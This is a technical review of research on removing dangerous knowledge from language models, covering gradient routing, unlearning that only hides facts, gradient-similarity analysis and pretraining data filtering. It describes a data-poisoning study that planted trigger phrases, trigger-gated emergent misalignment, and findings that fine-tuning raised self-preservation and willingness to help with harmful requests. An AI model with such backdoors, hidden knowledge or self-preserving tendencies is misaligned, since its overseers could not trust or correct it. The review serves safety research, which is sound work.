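Deeb and Roger suspect that unlearning teaches a model a general tendency to withhold a type of fact, and that fine-tuning on a few of those facts reverses this tendency. Their test can't prove that information is gone, because a model could hide each fact in a different way. They tried to create this harder case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays recovered from 35% to 83%.

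Later experiments support the same conclusion, since fine-tuning also undid RMU on Wikipedia and MaxEnt in the tests by Roland and colleagues. But those experiments fine-tuned and tested on text from the same subject, so they don't distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning as clearly. Testing a gradient-routed model on independent facts would show whether its ordinary parameters still contain knowledge from unlabeled examples that the model has merely stopped using.

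### Why a late region has less to attract

At the start of pretraining, the designated region and the ordinary parameters both encode almost nothing about the concept. After training, the ordinary parameters already predict forget data well, so little error remains for a new region to learn from. Schoepf and colleagues give this as the reason for REM's removal step. Without that step, the network would keep using its existing neurons instead of relearning the same features in new ones.

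The two-layer model introduced earlier shows how thorough the removal would have to be. Suppose half of the forget data is unlabeled, labeled examples change only the new region, and the region starts with a strength of 0.001. The ordinary parameters start with whatever the removal step left behind:

| Strength left in the ordinary parameters | Their final share of the fact |
|---|---|
| 1 (no removal) | 100% |
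| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 3% |

Removing 90% of the fact would thus achieve almost nothing once training on unlabeled examples resumed. REM partly avoids this problem by continuing to push the original neurons away from the corruption. But if unlearning only hides a fact, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, the fact's real strength could still be close to 1.

Removable parameters seem to need to be in place before the network learns the concept, but not necessarily before training begins. Ward and colleagues added their adapters to pretrained language models and still removed most of the cheating, probably because the models learned much of it only after the adapters were added. By contrast, Roland and colleagues added their LoRA matrices after the main network had learned from unlabeled forget text, and deleting the matrices removed no more than filtering did.

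A developer might also divide the network before knowing what to remove. *Learn to be Unlearned* sorts training data into clusters by meaning and trains a small router to choose which block of parameters receives most of each cluster's update. Later unlearning changes only the block associated with the unwanted example. This did less damage to other knowledge on two unlearning benchmarks. However, the clusters would have to match what the developer later wants to remove, and a cluster for laboratory methods could easily mix virology protocols with harmless ones.

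The effects of corrupted labels are probably easier to remove than knowledge of virology. Corrupted labels contradict the rest of the data, so removing their effect should make an image classifier more accurate. Virology is correct and helps to predict many other texts, so repairing the model on retain data could strengthen the features that the developer wants to remove. The found images in these experiments were also a random sample of the corrupted ones, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a developer has found none of the protocols.

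### The disagreement about methods applied after training

The commenter who asked Cloud and colleagues for a comparison with gradient ascent also suggested one with Potion followed by fine-tuning on retain data. This would test whether a developer needs a new region or could find the relevant parts of an ordinary network instead. Cloud and colleagues hadn't known of the work on corrective unlearning and agreed that the comparison would be interesting.

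Cloud and colleagues doubted, however, that methods applied after training could robustly remove a broad capability that training had strongly reinforced. They also argued that the smallest change that makes a model perform badly may be quite different from the smallest change that prevents it from relearning. Deeb and Roger's results support this argument. Still, Cloud and colleagues conceded that there wasn't enough evidence to settle the matter.

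The commenter mainly worried that routing throughout pretraining could make the whole model worse. Earlier modular networks never caught on because models that share all their parameters perform better. Methods applied after training take much less time to try. REM took about 11% as long as the original training of its image classifier.

A convincing test would use one language model and one set of incomplete labels, and start routing at several points, from the first step to the end of pretraining. The late versions would need a removal step like REM's, and Potion with fine-tuning would be the alternative that adds no new region. Researchers would compare leakage and relearning at equal retain loss, and test the models on independent facts that appeared only in unlabeled text. If the late versions did as well as the early ones, developers could wait until they found a problem before labeling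 anything. If leakage rose as soon as the ordinary parameters had learned the concept, developers would need at least some labels before that point.

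## Measurements of which related examples are affected

Deleting the region tests how much the rest of the network has learned about a kind of text, but not which texts it learned this from. Gradients measure this more directly, because they determine how each text would change each parameter. If they also predict absorption, a developer could identify the unlabeled texts that the region will probably fail to absorb without training a full model for every possible set of labels.

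### Gradient norms

Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in their bilingual model after training it with SGTM. For each test story, they computed the *relative gradient norm*

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

once for the designated region and once for the remaining parameters. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by the length of the parameters makes the small region comparable with the much larger rest of the network. The researchers turned off all masking, so every story acted on the network as an unlabeled one would.

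In relative terms, Spanish stories mainly updated the region, and English stories mainly updated the remaining parameters. Spanish stories also updated the region much more strongly than English stories did. Shilov and colleagues see this as evidence that localization reinforces itself, because the region's existing features draw further Spanish learning to it.

But updates to the remaining parameters were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. If Spanish had been learned in the region instead, Spanish stories should hardly have changed the other parameters. The similar update sizes are hard to reconcile with the very low leakage in the same experiments, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

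They are probably right, because steps of the same size can add up to very different amounts of learning. A hundred steps of length 1 move the parameters by 100 if they all go in the same direction, but by only about 10 if their directions are unrelated. Training on Spanish stories may have pushed the remaining parameters in inconsistent directions, or in directions that help only while the region is active.

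Relative norms can also make the region's share of the learning look larger than it is. The region had 1/32 of the attention heads and MLP neurons. If all weights are of similar size and a Spanish story's relative norm is four times as large in the region as elsewhere, the squared length of the gradient in the region and in the rest of the network is in the ratio 16 to 31. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length, so the region would account for only about a third of the improvement.

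The most serious limitation is that the researchers had trained this model with complete labels, so Spanish stories had never changed any ordinary parameters except the embeddings. The measurement therefore indicates which parameters an unlabeled story would change in a network that has already localized Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish is unlabeled from the start, both parts of the network learn the language at once, and the gradients could be quite different. A better test of absorption would repeat the measurement throughout such a training run and compare the results with those from an unrouted model.

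### Gradient similarity

Whether learning one text helps with another depends on the directions of their gradients. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on texts A and B. A training step on A subtracts $\eta g_A$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on B becomes

$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A\cdot g_B.$$

The *dot product* $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. The step on A also lowers the loss on B if this sum is positive, and raises it if the sum is negative.

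Take a network with only two parameters, one in the region and one outside it, and a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the effects of one training step on a labeled virology article, with and without a mask that blocks the outside parameter:

| Text | Gradient (region, outside) | Change in loss, no mask | Change in loss, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled virology article | (2, 1) | −0.05 | −0.04 |
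| Unlabeled virology protocol | (1, 2) | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Recipe | (−1, 2) | 0 | +0.02 |

For the protocol, the unmasked step gives $-0.01\times(2\times 1+1\times 2)=-0.04$. All three gradients have length $\sqrt5$, so comparing their norms can't show that the article helps with the protocol but not the recipe.

The mask also changes which texts the step affects. Without it, the step's effects on the recipe through the two parameters cancel out. The mask blocks one of these effects, so the recipe's loss rises. The reversed gradients that Cloud and colleagues used would multiply the article's outside entry by as much as −0.75. The step would then lower the protocol's loss by only 0.005, because the change to the outside parameter would make the protocol harder to predict.

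*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is 0.8 for the article and the protocol, and 0 for the article and the recipe. Researchers often report the cosine because it allows comparisons between texts of different difficulty, but the size of the effect depends on the dot product. Training on a text that the network already predicts well has little effect, even at a cosine of 1, because the text's gradient is short.

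Researchers might be able to settle the puzzle in Shilov and colleagues' results with the same formula. They could compute the gradient of the ordinary parameters on a Spanish story, once with the region on and once with it off. The dot product of these two gradients estimates how much training on an unlabeled Spanish story would improve the ablated model. If it is near zero, even large updates would barely improve the ablated model's Spanish.

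### Which parts of the effect can change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied these one-step effects in language models. They propose that fine-tuning can encourage certain hallucinations, such as answering one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, divides the effect of training on A into three factors:

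$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid B) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal A(B)\;\mathcal K(B,A)\;\mathcal G(A).$$

The left side is the change in the log-probabilities the network assigns after text B. $\mathcal G$ is the error on A, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. $\mathcal K$, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, measures how similarly the network's raw scores for the two texts depend on the parameters. $\mathcal A$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1. The full calculation requires a lot of computation for long answers, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies it to models that refuse harmless requests, uses only the first token.

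These factors help to separate the two effects that Ward and colleagues distinguish, inoculation and strict absorption. In inoculation, the region already predicts an unlabeled text well, so $\mathcal G$ is small and training on the text changes everything less. $\mathcal K$ is a sum over all parameters, so it splits into a part from the region and a part from the rest. In strict absorption, the region's part grows relative to the other.

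Fine-tuning may allow little strict absorption. Ren found that $\mathcal K$ stays relatively stable while a network learns to classify digits. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker version for fine-tuned language models, in which a text's relative influence on other texts stays roughly constant. If $\mathcal K$ never changed, strict absorption could hardly occur, because each text's updates would continue to be divided between the region and the rest of the network in much the same proportions. The additive model introduced earlier behaves this way. Strict absorption is more plausible early in pretraining, when the network is still forming its features.

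### Similar activations and similar meaning

Similar activations are only part of gradient similarity. Suppose that a text feeds the values $a$ into a weight matrix and that the error signal $\delta$ arrives at its outputs. The gradient for that matrix is the product $\delta a^\top$, so for one position in each text,

$$g_A\cdot g_B = (a_A\cdot a_B)\,(\delta_A\cdot\delta_B).$$

Two examples can have identical activations but opposite error signals. When an unfinished sentence has two possible endings, the activations at its last word are the same whichever ending is correct. If the network gives each ending a probability of 0.5, the error signals at its output are (−0.5, 0.5) for one ending and (0.5, −0.5) for the other. Their dot product is −0.5, so learning one ending makes the other less likely.

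*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes this conflict between facts that have similar activations but need different changes. It measures activation similarity and gradient similarity separately and finds that an edit's effect on neighboring facts does not simply rise or fall with activation similarity.

Similarity in meaning isn't a reliable substitute for gradient similarity either. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 sentence pairs from a benchmark in which people had rated how close the meanings were. The similarity of the sentences' embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, correlated poorly with the similarity of the sentences' gradients in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. But single sentences give noisy gradients, and the two measures might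 agree better when averaged over whole categories of text.

Sridharan and colleagues also sorted training examples into groups and trained a small adapter on each group. On a mixture of finance, fiction, programming and mathematics, grouping examples by similar gradients led to 59.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for grouping by similar embeddings and 38.3% for random groups. The methods differed in other ways too, so gradient similarity may not account for the whole gain.

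One of the groups combined programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", so it spanned both code and finance. Similarly, a virology protocol's gradients could be more like a recipe's than a virology article's.

### Side effects of knowledge edits

Knowledge editing can test whether gradient similarity predicts spread. An *edit* changes one fact in a trained model, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality from American to Syrian. Related answers should then change too, so that the model names Arabic as DiCaprio's language. These related changes are called *ripple effects*. Direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, but related answers usually change correctly less than 50% of the time.

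In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity between the gradient for an edited fact and the gradient for each related fact. They used two editing methods on Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL. Related answers improved more when the gradients were more similar, with a correlation as high as 0.85. The data formed two clusters, probably of successful and failed edits, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between those groups.

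However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the size of the change for facts that should have stayed the same. They take this to confirm that their measure applies to facts that ought to change. But a network's parameters contain no such distinction, so if shared parameters carry an edit to related facts, similarity should also predict unwanted changes. They may have found no significant correlation because these editing methods calculate a change to selected weights instead of taking ordinary gradient steps, so the one-step formula doesn't strictly apply.

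Some of the failures are a warning for anyone who plans labels according to meaning:

- After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, although the sentences are opposites. (The paper's abstract attributes this failure to *low* similarity, which contradicts its own measurements.)
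- The models sometimes answered "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. The gradient for this wrong answer was more similar to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
- In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, an edit in one language transferred poorly to the other. The gradient similarity was mostly near zero, even though the fact was the same.

The last case suggests that a region trained on English virology texts might absorb little from Chinese ones. But Baichuan dates from 2023, and newer models may share more between languages.

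How widely training on a text affects other examples also depends on how surprising the text is. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a language model that had learned a single text with the keyword "vermilion" then used the word for the color of human skin, polluted water and sand. Among many measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability was the most robust predictor of this spread. The one-step formula may explain this, since a less probable word produces a larger error and therefore a larger gradient.

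### Spread between distant subjects

Learning can spread between subjects that seem unrelated. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to misbehave in many areas besides programming. If the model learns to write such code only when the prompt contains a trigger, the wider misbehavior also appears only with the trigger.

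In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one language model to another through seemingly unrelated data that the first model generated. The proposed explanation is that the two models are close in parameter space, as they are when they share an initialization.

A short calculation shows why the subject of the data may hardly matter. Suppose that a teacher model differs from the shared starting point by a small change $d$ in its parameters. A student starts from the same point and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some text. To a first approximation, their outputs differ by $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs depend on the parameters. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top Jd$, and

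$$d\cdot(\eta J^\top Jd)=\eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves either toward the teacher or perpendicular to that direction, whatever the text is about. If $d$ came from a gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step will usually strengthen it too. A student with a different initialization has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Hunter and colleagues tested how well anyone can predict such side effects. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and fine-tuned three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. They then measured how much the other traits changed, and compared several ways of predicting those changes:

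| Predictor | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Average change from fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Best forecasts by another language model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |
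| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

Forecasts based on what the traits mean did fairly poorly. For example, training on cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training a model to claim that it is sentient strongly increased its tendency toward self-preservation.

The third row shows why an unrouted control matters. Much of the change in a trait was the same whichever other trait the researchers trained, and one of the models drifted back toward its state before instruction training almost regardless of the data. A researcher who looked at only one pair of traits could easily mistake this drift for a special connection between the two.

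The dot product in the one-step formula is the same in both directions, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* states a theorem that one-step influence is symmetric. In the last row, however, the effect of one trait on another after many steps of fine-tuning hardly predicted the reverse effect. With reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so the asymmetry depends on the training method. With either method, a gradient similarity measured once may be a poor predictor of the result of a long training run.

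Similarity in activations also predicted behavior poorly. Using an earlier set of traits, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models and recorded how each one's activations shifted on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, largely because of a component common to all the fine-tuning. After they removed that component, the shifts for traits with opposite behavior were no more opposed than those of random pairs. The researchers did not test gradient similarity, and they ran each fine-tuning only once.

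The best predictor may still be useful in practice. If absorption is as consistent between models as these side effects are, a developer could use a small model to find out which kinds of text the region fails to absorb, then label more of that text before training a large model.

### Digits that the network never saw

A network can also learn features useful for a concept without training on any examples of it. Cloud and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the *encoding*, and reconstructs the image from it, on handwritten digits from 5 to 9. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct digits from half of the encoding, 16 numbers, without changing the encoder. The decoder reconstructed 0 to 4 as accurately as 5 to 9.

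The table compares this with other ways of training the encoding. Errors are average differences per pixel. An error of about 0.32 on digits 0 to 4 means that the decoder draws nearly the same image whatever the digit. In the routed version, training on digits 5 to 9 could change only the half of the encoding that the decoder reads, and training on 0 to 4 could change only the other half.

| Training of the encoding | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
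|---|---|---|
| 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5–9 only, with a penalty on large encodings | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, with penalties but no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All digits, with penalties and routing | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, with a stronger penalty, 0–4 free to change both halves | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The first row measures entanglement. All digits consist of similar strokes and curves, so an encoding that can describe a 9 can also describe a 4. Neither perfect data filtering nor routing would have removed this information, because training on the retain data alone produces it. The decoder was trained separately, so the result shows what the encoding contains, not what the original network could already draw. A comparable case would be a model that has learned only general biology but needs very little further training to learn virology.

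The second row shows that the entanglement can be reduced. A penalty on large encodings pushed the network toward features specific to 5 to 9, and most of the information about the other digits disappeared. Cloud and colleagues needed such a penalty to separate the digits. In brief tests on a classifier of color photographs, however, the separation seemed to come from routing rather than the penalty, though routing also lowered accuracy considerably.

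The last row comes closest to the case of missing labels, because 0 to 4 could change either half. The half trained on 5 to 9 still ended up with less information about 0 to 4. But the stronger penalty applied only to that half, which favored encoding 0 to 4 elsewhere, so this is weak evidence for absorption.

### An experiment to connect similarity with absorption

None of these studies measured similarity before training and absorption afterward. An experiment could do so with virology and its neighbors:

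1. Collect a few dozen kinds of text, including virology articles, protocols, forum threads, articles in other languages, immunology, gene therapy and recipes.
2. Train a small ordinary model on all of them. At several checkpoints, measure how similar each kind is to the virology articles in its gradients and in its activations, and ask people to rate the similarity in meaning. An untrained network would not do, because it has not yet formed the features that the texts might share.
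3. Train a new model with gradient routing, labeling only the articles. Train an unrouted model with the same region as a control.
4. Delete the region from both models. For each kind of text, measure the leakage and how quickly the model relearns it.
5. Check which of the three similarities best predicts the difference between the routed model and the control.

Even a strong correlation could have another cause, such as the difficulty of the texts. Repeating the routed training with labels on the protocols instead of the articles would help test this. If gradient similarity determines absorption, the region should then absorb the kinds of text whose gradients are most similar to those of the protocols. Calculating leakage requires a separate set of ordinary models for each kind of text, so the experiment would be practical only at a small scale.

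In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that could be used for a related test. They divided 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing synthetic dataset, into six groups. They then trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, letting each group's personal details change only its own random 5% of the eligible parameters. Each fact therefore has a known location. They point out that methods for locating facts after training can't provide a known location, because comparing these methods with each other shows only whether they agree.

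To study absorption, researchers could leave some people in each group unlabeled, so that training on their details may change any parameter. They could then reset one group's parameters to their earlier values and see which unlabeled details the model loses. One person's phone number can't be predicted from another's, so the fictional people would also need facts in common, such as a birthplace shared by a family. Researchers could control the similarity directly by varying how much family members have in common.

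## Extending the labels with a classifier before training

The main alternative to relying on absorption is to extend the incomplete labels before training begins. A developer can train a classifier on the small labeled set, run it over the whole corpus, and discard the examples it flags. Studies of localized training mostly use filtering with fixed labels as a baseline, which leaves out the option of improving the labels first.

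### Rules that train a classifier

In *weak supervision*, people label data with rules that are easy to write but unreliable, instead of labeling each example by hand. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), users write these rules as *labeling functions*, short programs that return a label or abstain. For example, to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease, one function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. If the word is there, the function chooses a label based on which name comes first. Otherwise, it abstains.

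Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is without any correct labels, using only how often the rules agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three rules judge whether a text is virology, rule $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ on any text, and the rules make their mistakes independently. Let $m_{ij}$ be twice the rate at which rules $i$ and $j$ agree, minus 1. Then $m_{ij} = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$, and so

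$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the right side is $0.48\times0.32/0.24 = 0.64$. If rule 1 is better than chance, its accuracy is 90%.

Snorkel then combines the rules' votes into probabilistic labels and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier can learn patterns that no rule covers, so it can label texts that no rule labeled. In a user study, subject experts who wrote rules built models 2.8 times as fast as with seven hours of hand labeling, and the models' predictive performance was 45.5% higher on average.

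The assumption about mistakes fails if someone writes all three rules with journal articles in mind. The rules will then miss the same laboratory protocols, and their agreement on those protocols will make them look accurate. Snorkel can model correlations between rules, but it can't detect mistakes that all the rules share from their agreement alone.

### Precision and recall

*Recall* is the share of forget data that a classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged data that really is forget data. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion tokens contains 10 million tokens of virology. A classifier flags 20 million tokens, of which 9 million are virology. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. Filtering out the flagged tokens removes 11 million harmless tokens and leaves 1 million virology tokens in the corpus.

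Now the developer lowers the threshold, and the classifier flags 60 million tokens, including 9.8 million of virology. Recall rises to 98%, while precision falls to 16%. Only 200,000 virology tokens remain, a fifth as many as before, but the corpus also loses about 50 million harmless tokens.

Researchers often summarize a classifier by its *F1 score*, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Lowering the threshold in this example reduces F1 from 0.60 to 0.28, even though it removes more of the dangerous text. A developer who can accept losing more harmless text should therefore not choose the threshold with the best F1.

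### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering in language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to filter out fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They started from 24,453 labeled papers on this subject and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage of their pipeline is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which the language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the labeled papers. Documents that contain at least two of these terms go on to the second stage, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small text classifier. The labeled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had another language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles before training the classifier. This directly addresses the problem of labels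 that cover only part of a concept, but it helps only the second stage, because a forum thread with fewer than two blocklist terms never reaches the classifier.

The keyword blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, at 44% precision. Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to a classifier, but they are for the blocklist. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of test documents. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test couldn't include any web page that it missed. Precision on ordinary web text is probably well below 44%, since Llama labeled only about 11% of some 75,000 flagged web pages as on target.

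O'Brien and colleagues compared several filters. The strictest used only the blocklist and discarded 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. A milder version added the classifier in the final stage and discarded 4.96% of documents there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
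|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores about 25%. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The milder filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing in that column, and most of its advantage when the model couldn't compare the options. The filter hardly affected general knowledge.

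The removal was also fairly durable. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the target biology, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. However, they could answer many questions when the prompt included the relevant passage, so filtering offers little protection if a model can look up the information.

The pipeline added less than 1% to the training computation, even with the classifier in both stages. EleutherAI concludes in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, because discarding roughly a tenth of the data did so little harm. That seems right for these benchmarks, but broad benchmarks could easily miss a loss of knowledge in a narrow, harmless specialty.

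### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% relative reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

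$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The models scored close to chance even without the filter, so the percentage is imprecise. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41%. The filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

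A high score on a convenient test set is weak evidence that filtering with a classifier will remove a capability. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing, so they generated some with a language model. The best classifier on these was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing harmful content, which had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers tried filtering with the small model first and the prompted one second. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filter, although filtering with the small model alone worked well. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

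### Labeling individual tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a mostly harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical.

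#### Weak labels from a sparse autoencoder

Labels for individual tokens are hard to find, so the researchers produced them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable subject. The labeling had three steps:

1. One language model described in words what each feature of a public autoencoder for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, responds to. Another picked out the medical descriptions. After discarding descriptions that fit their features poorly, the researchers kept 600 features.
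2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations or more above their average activity.
3. They also labeled any neighboring token on which at least one of the features was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

The third step lets a label spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". It resembles label propagation, except that labels spread along a sentence instead of between similar texts.

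Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It is a linear classifier on the combined activations of two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left. Context on both sides matters because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. The final version reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

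#### How much it removed

The researchers ignored the loss on medical tokens and, in one version, also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With placeholders, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. In both cases the gap widened as models grew.

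The factor of 7,000 needs some caution because it is an extrapolation from unfiltered models whose compute differed by a factor of only about 900. A model that was never trained to predict a medical word will also underestimate how common the word is, which raises its loss in the same way as an uncalibrated ablation. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, which underestimating word frequencies can't explain.

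#### Generalizing beyond the labels

Rathi and Radford tested whether a classifier can improve on poor labels. Giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document made their token classifier only slightly worse. They also used weak classifiers, built on a 13-million-parameter model, to label training data for stronger ones. The strong token classifier made fewer errors than the weak one, as theories of weak-to-strong generalization predict under suitable conditions, but the strong document classifier was consistently worse than its weak counterpart.

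The difference may arise because a document provides many tokens, so a token classifier can learn from the correctly labeled majority of a passage even when some labels are wrong. This wouldn't help with a kind of medical text that the teacher misses entirely, a case the experiment didn't include.

#### Errors and model size

To study label errors, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models with up to 521 million parameters. The classifier's labels already differed from the autoencoder's on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of them raises this error rate to about 19%, rather than 21%, because a few flips correct mistakes. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a smaller effect.

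A lower threshold can make up for much of this, especially in larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective in models much larger than theirs. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

### How much a few missed examples matter

Research on data poisoning supports that worry. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase, to make the models write gibberish after the phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but didn't work with 100.

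The number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same as models grew, but their share of the training data shrank because larger models trained on more text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Shilov and colleagues argue that if the number of documents needed to teach dangerous knowledge also stayed the same, filters would have to become more accurate as models grow.

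But results from a planted trigger are an imperfect guide to how models learn ordinary knowledge. All 250 documents demonstrate the same simple rule, and other text has little bearing on it because the trigger hardly occurs elsewhere. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and 250 missed texts might each contain a different one. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of behaviors and leave open whether more complex ones need more examples.

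The rest of the corpus also teaches part of an ordinary skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this with models that predict chess moves. When a player's king is in check, only moves that end the check are legal. The researchers trained models on only a fraction $f$ of the replies to check, though the models could still read the others. They then compared models with equal loss on all other moves. The odds that a model preferred a legal reply closely followed

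$$\text{odds}(f) = f\cdot\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0),$$

where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on every reply and odds(0) to one trained on none.

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1, or 95%, with full training and 1 to 1, or 50%, with none. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples then gives odds of $0.1\times20+0.9\times1=2.9$, or 74%. The missed examples matter a lot, but even perfect filtering would leave the model at 50%. For a planted trigger, odds(0) would be close to zero.

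The formula depends on the *share* of examples that remains, not their number. Consistent with this, keeping only a tenth of the replies set back models with 10 million to 3 billion parameters by about the same amount, again when compared at equal loss on other moves. The formula also worked for 7-billion-parameter models that had trained on only 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. It was much less accurate for several other skills, such as closing rings in written chemical formulas, unless the researchers fitted extra parameters.

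A model trained on the rest of the corpus can also learn a withheld skill later from little data. When Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on replies that had been entirely withheld from it, it needed at most 0.8% of the tokens that an untrained model would need, or between 3% and 7.5% counting the steps that restarted the optimizer. This share fell as the model improved at chess generally. For virology, even a filter with perfect recall might therefore protect less in a more capable model.

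### Inspecting errors or absorbing them

A developer can look for a classifier's errors before training. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist left about 375 million documents of the main corpus unflagged. If someone read a random 10,000 of them and found three on hazardous biology, the developer could estimate that the unflagged documents included about 110,000 on that subject. The developer could then study the three, add new terms and run the classifier again.

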